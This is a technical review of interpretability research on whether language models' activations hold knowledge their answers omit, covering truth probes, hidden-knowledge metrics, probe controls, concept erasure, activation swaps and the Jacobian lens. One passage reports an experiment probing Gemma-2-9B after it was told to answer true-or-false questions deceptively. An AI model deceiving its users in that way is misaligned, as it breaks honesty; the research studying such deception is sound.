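A model can give a wrong answer even though its activations separate the right answer from the wrong one. The first truth probes did not test this directly. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to detect false statements from a model's activations, and Marks and Tegmark studied the linear structure of true and false statements in activations. Both studies only had the model read statements it was given, so the probes could not show whether its activations held correct information that its own answers would have left out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, add that made-up falsehoods are often unlikely sentences, so a probe trained on them may only detect how likely a sentence is, which the model's output probabilities already show.

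### Training a probe to find wrong answers

Later work used the model's own answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic and common-sense reasoning. They labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, and dropped refusals, which are easy to recognise from the text.

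The next step is to choose which activation to read. A 50-token response from a 32-layer model has 1,600 of them. Earlier studies usually took the last token of the response or of the question. Orgad and colleagues tried every layer and position, and found the strongest signal in middle to late layers at the exact answer tokens. These are the tokens whose replacement would change whether the answer is right, such as those of "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) makes the same choice.

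The probe estimates the probability that the answer is right as σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w and b are fitted to labelled cases, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Keeping the probe linear limits the risk that it computes the answer itself, and control tasks measure that risk.

The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table compares probes at three positions against a detector that uses only the lowest logit among the answer's tokens.

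| What the detector reads | Mistral-7B, trivia | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, trivia | Llama-3-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Activation at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Activation at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Activation at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

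Choosing the right token helped the output-based detector too. On Mistral's trivia answers, its AUC was only 0.63 when it used the lowest logit in the whole response. When both detectors used the right token, the probe's lead on Llama's trivia answers was just 0.04. The probe in the second row uses activations from the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so it can only be detecting how likely the model is to get that question right. It would give every answer to the same question the same score.

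A probe needs to be tested on data that wasn't used to train it or to choose its layer, since the best score among 32 layers is partly luck. It also needs to be tested on new topics. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, the AUC was usually above 0.5 but rarely beat that of the logit-based detector. Even this scoring was generous, because they counted a reversed signal as a success, and someone using the probe on a new task wouldn't know that the signal was reversed. Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several representations of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

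They also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. Accuracy rose on all three tasks they tried, by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. They defined those groups by the model's sampled answers, so in many of them its usual answer was wrong and accuracy had a lot of room to rise.

Picking a correct answer from several may not require a model's activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that chose among four answers to each of 39 questions. It picked a right answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, picked a right answer 35 times. On a second set, which excluded answers without a readable result, the probe was right on 27 of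 32 questions and the surface selector on 24. That difference is too small to show whether using activations helped.

### Recall is not truth

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that such probes mostly detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. A model might wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together in its training text. For an obscure person, it has no such association and produces some plausible city. To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They classed an error as driven by an association if the change was larger than the average for right answers.

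On Llama-3-8B, their best probe reached an AUC of 0.93 at separating right answers from errors not driven by an association, but only 0.69 for association-driven errors. The probability of the answer token did worse on both, at 0.86 and 0.49. The probe read the last layer at the end of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues found that a different layer and token worked best, so a better-placed probe might catch more of the association-driven errors. Still, the result suggests that a probe can score well on a mixed set of questions by detecting whether the model is familiar with the subject.

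A probe can't use familiarity with the subject to choose between two answers to the same question, so comparing such answers is a better test of whether the model knows the fact.

### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues built their definition on such comparisons. Take a question q, its right answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and give each answer a a score S(q, a). The model's knowledge of the question is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher:

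K = (pairs with S(q, right) > S(q, wrong)) / (all right–wrong pairs).

Suppose the question asks for the capital of Austria, the right answers are "Vienna" and "Wien", and the wrong ones are "Salzburg", "Graz" and "Linz". There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. If the model's output probabilities rank the answers Vienna, Salzburg, Graz, Linz, Wien, then Vienna beats all three wrong answers and Wien beats none, so K = 3/6 = 0.50. If a probe ranks them Vienna, Salzburg, Wien, Graz, Linz, five pairs are in the right order and K = 5/6 ≈ 0.83. The model has hidden knowledge if the score from activations is higher than any score from output probabilities by a statistically significant margin. Here the relative gap is 67%. (An appendix to the paper divides by ten in a similar example with five candidates, but the definition gives six pairs.)

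Gekhman and colleagues tested three output scores. The first is the probability of the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities. The second adjusts this for length. For the third, they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and compared the probabilities of the letters that stood for "correct" and "incorrect". The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had processed the question and answer.

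The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each, asking who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. The answers are hard to guess, and each question has only one, though it may be phrased in several ways. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the one it produced when the most likely token was chosen at each step. They also added the reference answer if it was missing, which happened for 64% of questions. Another language model judged which answers were right, and its accuracy was above 99% when checked against human labels.

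The probe gave a higher K than the best output score for every model and every type of question. The last two columns of the table show how often the model's usual answer was right and how often the sampled answer the probe scored highest was right.

| Model | Relative gap in K | Usual answer right | Probe's choice right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14% | 22.1% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 18.8% | 22.0% |
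| Gemma-2-9B | 57% | 22.7% | 23.7% |
| Average | 40% | 21.2% | 23.7% |

The 40% gap is a relative increase in K, such as a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. It does not mean that two-fifths of a model's knowledge is hidden. In a smaller test with 200 answers per question, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 12.5%, close to that of the much smaller Llama, so it is hard to say how the gap depends on model size.

A large gap doesn't guarantee better answers either. Gemma had the largest gap and gained the least from letting the probe choose. K is highest when every phrasing of the right answer ranks above every wrong one, but a user needs only one right answer at the top. In the Austrian example, both rankings already put Vienna first. Choosing the answer with the highest overall probability was right 22.3% of the time on average, so using the probe improved on the outputs by only 1.4 percentage points.

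### Right answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of questions, the probe scored the added reference answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model had never produced it. The model would probably produce such an answer in fewer than about 0.3% of samples.

Chance accounts for some of these cases. If each question without a correct sample had ten wrong candidates, random ranking would put the reference answer first in about 5% of all questions. With a hundred, it would do so in about 0.6%. A thousand samples about an obscure person's spouse probably contain many more than ten different names, so most of the 9% is likely not due to chance, but a comparison with a random ranker would have made this clearer.

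One of the paper's examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. It never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", though it sometimes said "Volvo". Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The right answer ranked higher in three pairs using the answer's probability, in five when the model was asked to check the answer, and in all eight using the probe.

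This counts as perfect knowledge, even though the probe assigned low probabilities. It gave "Volvo Buses" a 0.465 probability of being right, and "Volvo" (0.080) scored only slightly higher than "BMW Group" (0.065). Used as a yes-or-no classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the probe would have rejected every answer.

Getting such answers into the list of candidates would help a lot. When the reference answer was always included, the answer the probe scored highest was right 32.0% of the time, up from 23.7%. This requires having the reference answer already, so the gain is a measure of what better sampling could achieve.

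### What the probe's labels contribute

The probe was trained on 2,000 questions, each with one answer labeled right and one labeled wrong, whereas the output scores needed no training. Some of the 40% could therefore come from the labels.

Gekhman and colleagues reply that the training set contained no facts that would help with the test. No person, book or company appeared in both sets. They also trained classifiers on the words of the questions and answers, and on averages of the tokens' input vectors. These classifiers learned the training set almost perfectly but scored between 49% and 51% on new pairs, where guessing gives 50%. A linear probe on hidden states scored 64.0%. If the probe had relied on memorised facts or tell-tale words, the simpler classifiers should have beaten chance too.

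A probe trained on a model's ordinary answers could learn to detect whether a question is familiar to the model rather than whether an answer is correct, because most of the correct answers come from familiar questions and most of the wrong ones from unfamiliar questions. To try to prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues used only questions that the model normally answered correctly, and obtained the wrong answers by sampling at a high temperature. They consider their result a lower bound, since a better method of reading activations might find more knowledge.

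This is good evidence against memorised facts as the explanation, but labels can also help by training the probe to find the combination of activation values that tracks correctness. The output scores were not fitted to labels in this way. Rescaling one of them would not have helped, because K depends only on the order of the answers, but a classifier trained on all three scores, or on many logits, might have ranked the answers better.

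The definition requires the probe to beat every possible function of the output probabilities, and the study tried only three. Nazir and colleagues proved that a few thousand log-probabilities are normally enough to recover the final state. The probe's K fell only slightly in the last layers, so a linear reader trained on the full log-probabilities could probably match most of the probe's advantage. The study doesn't measure how much of the 40% would remain after such a comparison, but it does show that the three usual output scores miss information that a trained probe can read.

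### Likely tokens that the model did not choose

Some answers that a model doesn't state are easy to see in its output probabilities. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models about films, books and general facts from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. They told the models to say "unsure" if they didn't know. They measured Hits@k, the share of questions for which at least one of the k most likely tokens matches the right answer. If a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but "Olympia" is its third most likely token, the question counts as a hit for k = 5.

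For Llama-3-8B and the best-known DBpedia subjects, Hits@5 was 48.3% and Hits@100 was 90.5%. (The main text gives 57.9% for k = 5, which is higher than any of the appendix's DBpedia figures for this model at that k.) These numbers exaggerate what the model knows, because a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer. For example, "utopia" would match "Olympia". Some of the matches among 100 tokens will be accidental, and there is no baseline for estimating how many. Even Hits@1 was 17.2%, while the model's accuracy on the best-known subjects was 9.8%.

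A second experiment is more convincing. Tao and colleagues removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens from the candidates, then had the model continue from the most likely remaining token. On the best-known DBpedia subjects, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B, the largest gain, and from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B. Mistral-7B hardly improved. But most of the forced answers were wrong. Llama-3-8B had given uninformative responses to more than half of the questions, and its accuracy rose by only 3.8 points, so fewer than one in ten of those responses became correct.

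So part of the difference between the knowledge in a model and the answers it gives comes from how it selects an answer. But that selection step can't explain the 40% gap, because Gekhman and colleagues used output scores to rank all the candidates, and a right answer that comes second loses only one comparison.

### A verdict on the wrong side of a threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a case where a model's logits contained nearly all the information about whether a conclusion followed from its premises, while its answers contained none. They gave Qwen3-0.6B premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model said YES in all 1,200 trials, although half the conclusions had one change that made them invalid. A linear probe, tested on types of argument that were not in its training data,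 distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

Subtracting the logit for NO from the logit for YES separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, without any training. The difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was always positive, so the model always chose YES. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold of about 2.93 on other arguments, and counting only differences above it as YES raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

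The probe's advantage over the logits shrank from 0.076 for this model to 0.008 for Qwen3-8B. The advantage was larger when the small model had to work out where an ant ends up after two or three moves on a grid, which it could only partly do. The probe's AUC on that task was 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the logits. The probe's high score on the logic task was partly due to how plausible the conclusions were, since a probe given the conclusions without the premises still scored 0.817.

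When the models wrote their own conclusions instead of judging one, the text was enough to identify many errors. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, while a probe on hidden states reached 0.818. Wrong answers were often fragments. The short names in *Inside-Out* contain fewer such clues, and its word-based classifiers extracted no useful signal from them.

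A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the answers. The choice of labels might explain some of it. When Villuri and colleagues replaced words such as YES and NO with the letters A and B, Qwen3-4B's logits ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards in one arrangement, with an AUC of 0.03. The best output score in *Inside-Out* also relied on these letters, with A for "correct". That is a more natural choice than the B that caused the reversal, but the score may still have understated what the models could report in words.

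### Visual details without names

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also perform worse than their internal features allow. Fu and colleagues reported this in 2025 and attributed it to the language model that produces the answer. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gap and looked for its cause. They marked a point in one picture and asked the model which of four points in a second picture corresponded to it. For comparison, they took the activations for each marked region from one layer of the language model and chose the option whose activations were most similar to those of the reference point. This method needs labels only to pick the best layer, so it largely avoids the training problem in *Inside-Out*.

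The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing would score 25%.

| What the model has to match | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Comparing activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts with a name, such as a pedal | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Parts without a common name | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes, such as a star | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Random squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |

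The model's better answer trailed the comparison of activations by 3.3 points for parts with names, 13.7 for parts without names, and 29.0 for squiggles. The model seems to match objects by naming them. Written reasoning made the model worse at matching squiggles, and Shahgir and colleagues found that it described them inaccurately. The pattern held for most of the models they tested, though in the smallest InternVL3.5 model the gap was larger for parts with names.

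Teaching models arbitrary names for new shapes improved their accuracy. Training them directly on the matching task improved it further, and these models apparently did not rely on names. The architecture can therefore use the visual detail, but ordinary training had not taught the models to do so. The researchers chose which regions to compare and compared the activations themselves, so the comparison doesn't show that a model had already found the match.

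*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model may not recognise a concept that its vision and language components have both learned if the concept was missing from the paired data used to train them together. The paper attributes this to differences between visual and textual data, and predicts that increasing model size alone will probably not fix it. In the tests by Shahgir and colleagues, the gap for parts without names shrank only from 18.0 to 13.7 points as Qwen3-VL grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters.

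## Checking that a probe has found something the model has

Researchers train probes on labelled examples, so a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the model. It can learn the task itself, pick up a cue that correlates with the property, or read information in the activations that the model never uses.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found examples of the first two problems. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict those tags. A probe with one hidden layer learned the random tags with 92.8% accuracy, so it could memorise a tag for nearly every word. When trained on the real tags, the same kind of probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in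 "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs of a name and of a plural into a distinction that ELMo may not make.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) created the third problem on purpose in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Yet a probe could tell past from present in one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% in a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the figures were 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

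In a simpler experiment, their network judged whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a "c", which was irrelevant to the task, at random into half the strings. A probe still detected it well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

### Checks on what the probe reads

Hewitt and Liang call the random tagging a control task. A word keeps its random tag in every sentence, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising the tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

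| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags but 21.6 on the random ones, so its slight advantage on the real tags could easily come from memorisation.

Selectivity also depends on how easily a probe can identify the word from the activations. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are harder to identify from that layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

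A probe can have high selectivity even if it reads only a cue that correlates with the property, so the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes too strong a claim when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. Ruling out a cue requires a control designed for that cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would work. States from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. On average, the real probes' AUC was higher than the controls' by 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so they were detecting more than position.

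Running the same probe on an untrained network shows how much of the probe's accuracy depends on what the model learned. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe still tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 97.2% for the trained network. Nearly all of the probe's accuracy was therefore available without any learned use of context.

A text-only baseline gets the model's prompt and any output the model had produced by then, but no activations. It should be trained on the same examples as the probe. The probe behind the 40% gap in hidden knowledge passed a test like this, since classifiers trained only on the words did no better than chance. In Ravichander and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, adding up a sentence's word vectors without regard to order gave 83.7% accuracy on tense, slightly more than any of the networks that read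 the sentence in order. If a probe only ties with the baseline, the activations gave it no advantage, but the model may still have the information. The result also depends on how strong the baseline is, since a large language model may work out the property from the text alone.

Testing a probe on new topics and phrasings reveals when it relies on cues specific to one dataset. Ravichander and colleagues kept the words most closely tied to each property from appearing in both the training and test sets, so a probe for tense could not succeed by memorising a list of past-tense verbs. Negated statements are a useful test for probes of truth because adding "not" reverses the answer while leaving most of the words unchanged. A probe's failure on such tests is harder to interpret, since a model might represent the same property differently in different contexts.

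### Erasing a property

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions in the activations. Accuracy can't show which of these directions, if any, the model uses, so finding out requires an intervention.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased properties from BERT's final activations and measured how well it could still predict words. To erase a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no such classifier beat guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. They also gave the correct labels back and retrained the output step to see whether the missing property was enough to explain the damage.

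A linear probe was 85.1% accurate at identifying where phrases begin, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. But erasing this information did not lower BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random deletion lowered it only to 89.7%.

This eraser is crude, though. To remove grammatical relations between words, it deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a more precise eraser based on a theorem: no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. The LEACE method equalises the averages with the smallest possible change to the activations:

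x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the overall average, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P selects the directions in which the class averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while the older eraser removed 360.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT experiment with both erasers. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% with nothing erased.

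| Property | Older eraser | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

In two of the three cases, random deletion did more harm than the older eraser, so those results don't show whether BERT uses the property. With LEACE, erasing the property always did more harm than random deletion. For broad parts of speech, however, the drop was 4 points with LEACE, compared with 21 with the older eraser, which suggests that most of the older eraser's effect came from damaging other information.

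LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose one number in the activation is always 0 for nouns, while for verbs it is −1 three times out of four and 3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a nonlinear classifier can still separate the classes perfectly, and the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear too. Even a linear score can still rank examples by class, since a random verb scores below a random noun 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not extend to AUC, which measures ranking.

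Later layers can also restore what an eraser removed. After Elazar and colleagues erased broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The LEACE paper therefore erased parts of speech at every layer in turn. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised it to 3.24, so relying on that eraser would have greatly exaggerated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

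### Swapping activations between inputs

Researchers can also test whether a model uses what a probe finds by copying part of an activation from one input to another. Copying the whole activation, as in the rhyme experiments, also transfers everything else that differs between the inputs, so copying only the component along a single direction is a more specific test.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this swap with people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. Each prompt gave a name followed by "was born in 19", so the model's next digit gave the decade. If the activation for someone born in the 1920s has a value of 1 along the probe's direction v, and the activation for someone born in the 1980s has a value of 5, the swap adds 4v to the first activation. If the model uses this direction, its prediction should move towards the 1980s.

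| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the predicted decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| None (no swap) | – | 13.7 |
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Linear probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained to make swaps work | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The most accurate probe had found a direction that made no difference to the model. The reason is in the formula for the weight that a probe gives to each independent direction of variation:

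w = covariance with the property / (variance + λ/n).

Here λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with birth year. Another has a variance of only 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 with birth year, which might be due to chance. With no penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe gives the second direction 40 times the weight of the first. With λ/n = 1, the weights become 0.2 and about 0.001.

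Emneby and colleagues tested the Llama probes on the same 8,000 examples used to fit them, and each probe had 4,096 weights. The ordinary probe's low reading error is therefore partly due to overfitting, and a test on new names might have revealed this. But they found the same pattern in one of Shai and colleagues' small belief-state networks using every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling error can't explain that result. They also chose the penalty that worked best in interventions, and a penalty chosen for reading accuracy might do worse.

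Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B after telling the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Only 12 of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

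Part of this gap arises because the team chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. When they chose features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was much smaller (12.2% against 8.5%). Removing the shared features also didn't make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", whichever answer was correct.

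### Editing the board in an Othello network

An intervention is more convincing when it changes the output in a detailed way that researchers can predict. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. A legal move in Othello must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The training data contained only the list of squares played, not the board or the rules. Even so, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

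A nonlinear probe trained to predict the contents of each square had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe never got below 25.4% on an untrained network, so the probe was not simply computing the board from the moves.

Li and colleagues then picked a square and adjusted the activation until the probe's output for that square changed. They edited the last position at every layer from the fourth to the eighth, because after an edit to only one layer, the next could restore the original disc, presumably using information from earlier positions. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing moves and wrong ones. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. Random damage would hardly ever produce the right set of moves for an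 impossible board, so this is strong evidence that the network uses the information that the probe reads.

Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of at least 20.4%, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the problem was the labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. To get the colour, a probe has to compute the exclusive-or of ownership and whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes worked, and adding vectors to the activations was enough to control the network's moves. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later work found linear board representations even in transformers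 with a single layer.

### When an intervention changes nothing

Ravichander and colleagues argue that if a model stays accurate after researchers suppress a property, it doesn't need that property for the task. This seems right about need if the suppression is complete, but a model that normally uses one copy of some information can fall back on another. Shu divided the hidden units of several networks into four blocks and found recognisable traces of the same information across them, so disabling one block might change nothing even if the network normally uses it.

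The intervention may also come too late. Erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's final activations had no effect. But when Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, erasing the boundaries from some middle layers lowered its accuracy, so BERT may have finished using them before the last layer.

Averages can also hide an effect. Shu found that in Qwen2.5, the same change to the activations had opposite average effects on the answer under two ways of presenting the question. A researcher who pooled the two would underestimate how much the information mattered. Changing activations along a single direction may also miss a property that the model spreads over several. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in BAGEL, a model that handles text and images, a probe could read a property but changing the activations along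 one direction had no effect.

Before interpreting a null result, researchers need to know that their method can produce an effect. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) set this requirement before trying to steer a model's written reasoning. The method failed the check, so the paper drew no conclusion for or against a causal effect. A later, exploratory swap often changed which answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The swapped information seems to affect the model's next words much more than its final answer.

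The table sets out which conclusion each check supports.

| Result | Conclusion it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any probe beats guessing on new examples | Recoverable | The probe may have worked out the property itself |
| A linear probe has high selectivity | Readable | It may be reading a correlated cue |
| A probe does better on the trained network than on an untrained one | Training made the property more readable | The model may not use it |
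| A probe beats a text-only baseline | More readable from the activations than from the text | A stronger text reader might catch up |
| A probe works on new topics and phrasings | Readable beyond one dataset | The new data may share the same cue |
| Erasing the property does more harm than random erasure | Used at that layer | The eraser may have removed related information |
| A swap or edit changes the output as predicted | Used at that place, for that output | The change may have altered something else as well |
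| An intervention that works elsewhere has no effect | Weak evidence that the property is not used at that place, for that output | The model may have another copy, or store it in another form |

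## Reading activations in words

A probe can extract only the information that researchers trained it to extract. A probe for birth years, for example, can't show that a model has detected a bug in code. Researchers who don't yet know what to look for need a method that turns an activation into words without a topic chosen in advance.

The simplest such method is the logit lens, which reads an earlier layer as if it were the last. It works well in late layers but gives mostly noise in early ones, because different layers encode information differently. The tuned lens corrects for this, but it is trained to match the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate steps. One prompt required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars and then its colour. The tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way up the network. The logit lens gave "Mars", but below 58% it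 gave fragments such as "vah".

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic built a map that measures what an activation disposes the model to say, either now or later. Suppose someone nudges the activation h(t) at one layer and position t by a tiny amount. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final activation at that position and at later ones. For tiny nudges, the change is proportional to the nudge, and the matrix of proportions is called the Jacobian. The team averaged it over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, and over all pairs of positions with t′ at or after t:

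J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t).

There is one such matrix per layer. To read an activation h, the lens replaces all the later layers with J and then applies the model's usual output step:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the few highest-scoring tokens serve as the description. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, this method is the logit lens.

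The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. In a question about legs, an activation for "spider" may push the model towards "eight", but across a thousand unrelated prompts it should mostly push the model towards "spider". The Jacobian also measures the effect of changing an activation, whereas the tuned lens learns which outputs tend to accompany that activation. The Jacobian lens was tested on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. It found the step more reliably than the logit lens and the tuned lens did, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets.

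Some of the steps it finds affect the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" is among the top words in the middle layers. The team measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The answer changed to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the answer that fit the swapped-in word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

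Swaps of the intermediate step, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6". This suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number. If the "spider" direction simply contained a bit of "8", both kinds of swap should start to work at the same depth.

### How much is never said

The output matrix and J together give every token a direction in the activation space. There are more tokens than coordinates, so a weighted sum of enough of these directions could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that only a few of them can reproduce:

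h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with every c at least 0 and k usually no more than 25.

The limit of 25 is roughly where adding another token direction improves the fit no more than adding a random direction would.

The J-space part of activations is small, never accounting for more than 10% of their variance after subtracting what the same number of random directions explained. The team also built vectors for many concepts. For each concept, they recorded the activation before the model replied to "Tell me about" the concept, then subtracted the average over other concepts. The J-space accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of these vectors' variance.

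They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and they used different parts of these vectors to swap its choice for another. A second experiment did the same for the unspoken step in two-step questions, with vectors that were 10% to 15% inside the J-space.

| What the swap changes | New item among the model's top five words | Two-step answer changes to match |
|---|---|---|
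| Token directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept's vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the relevant J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

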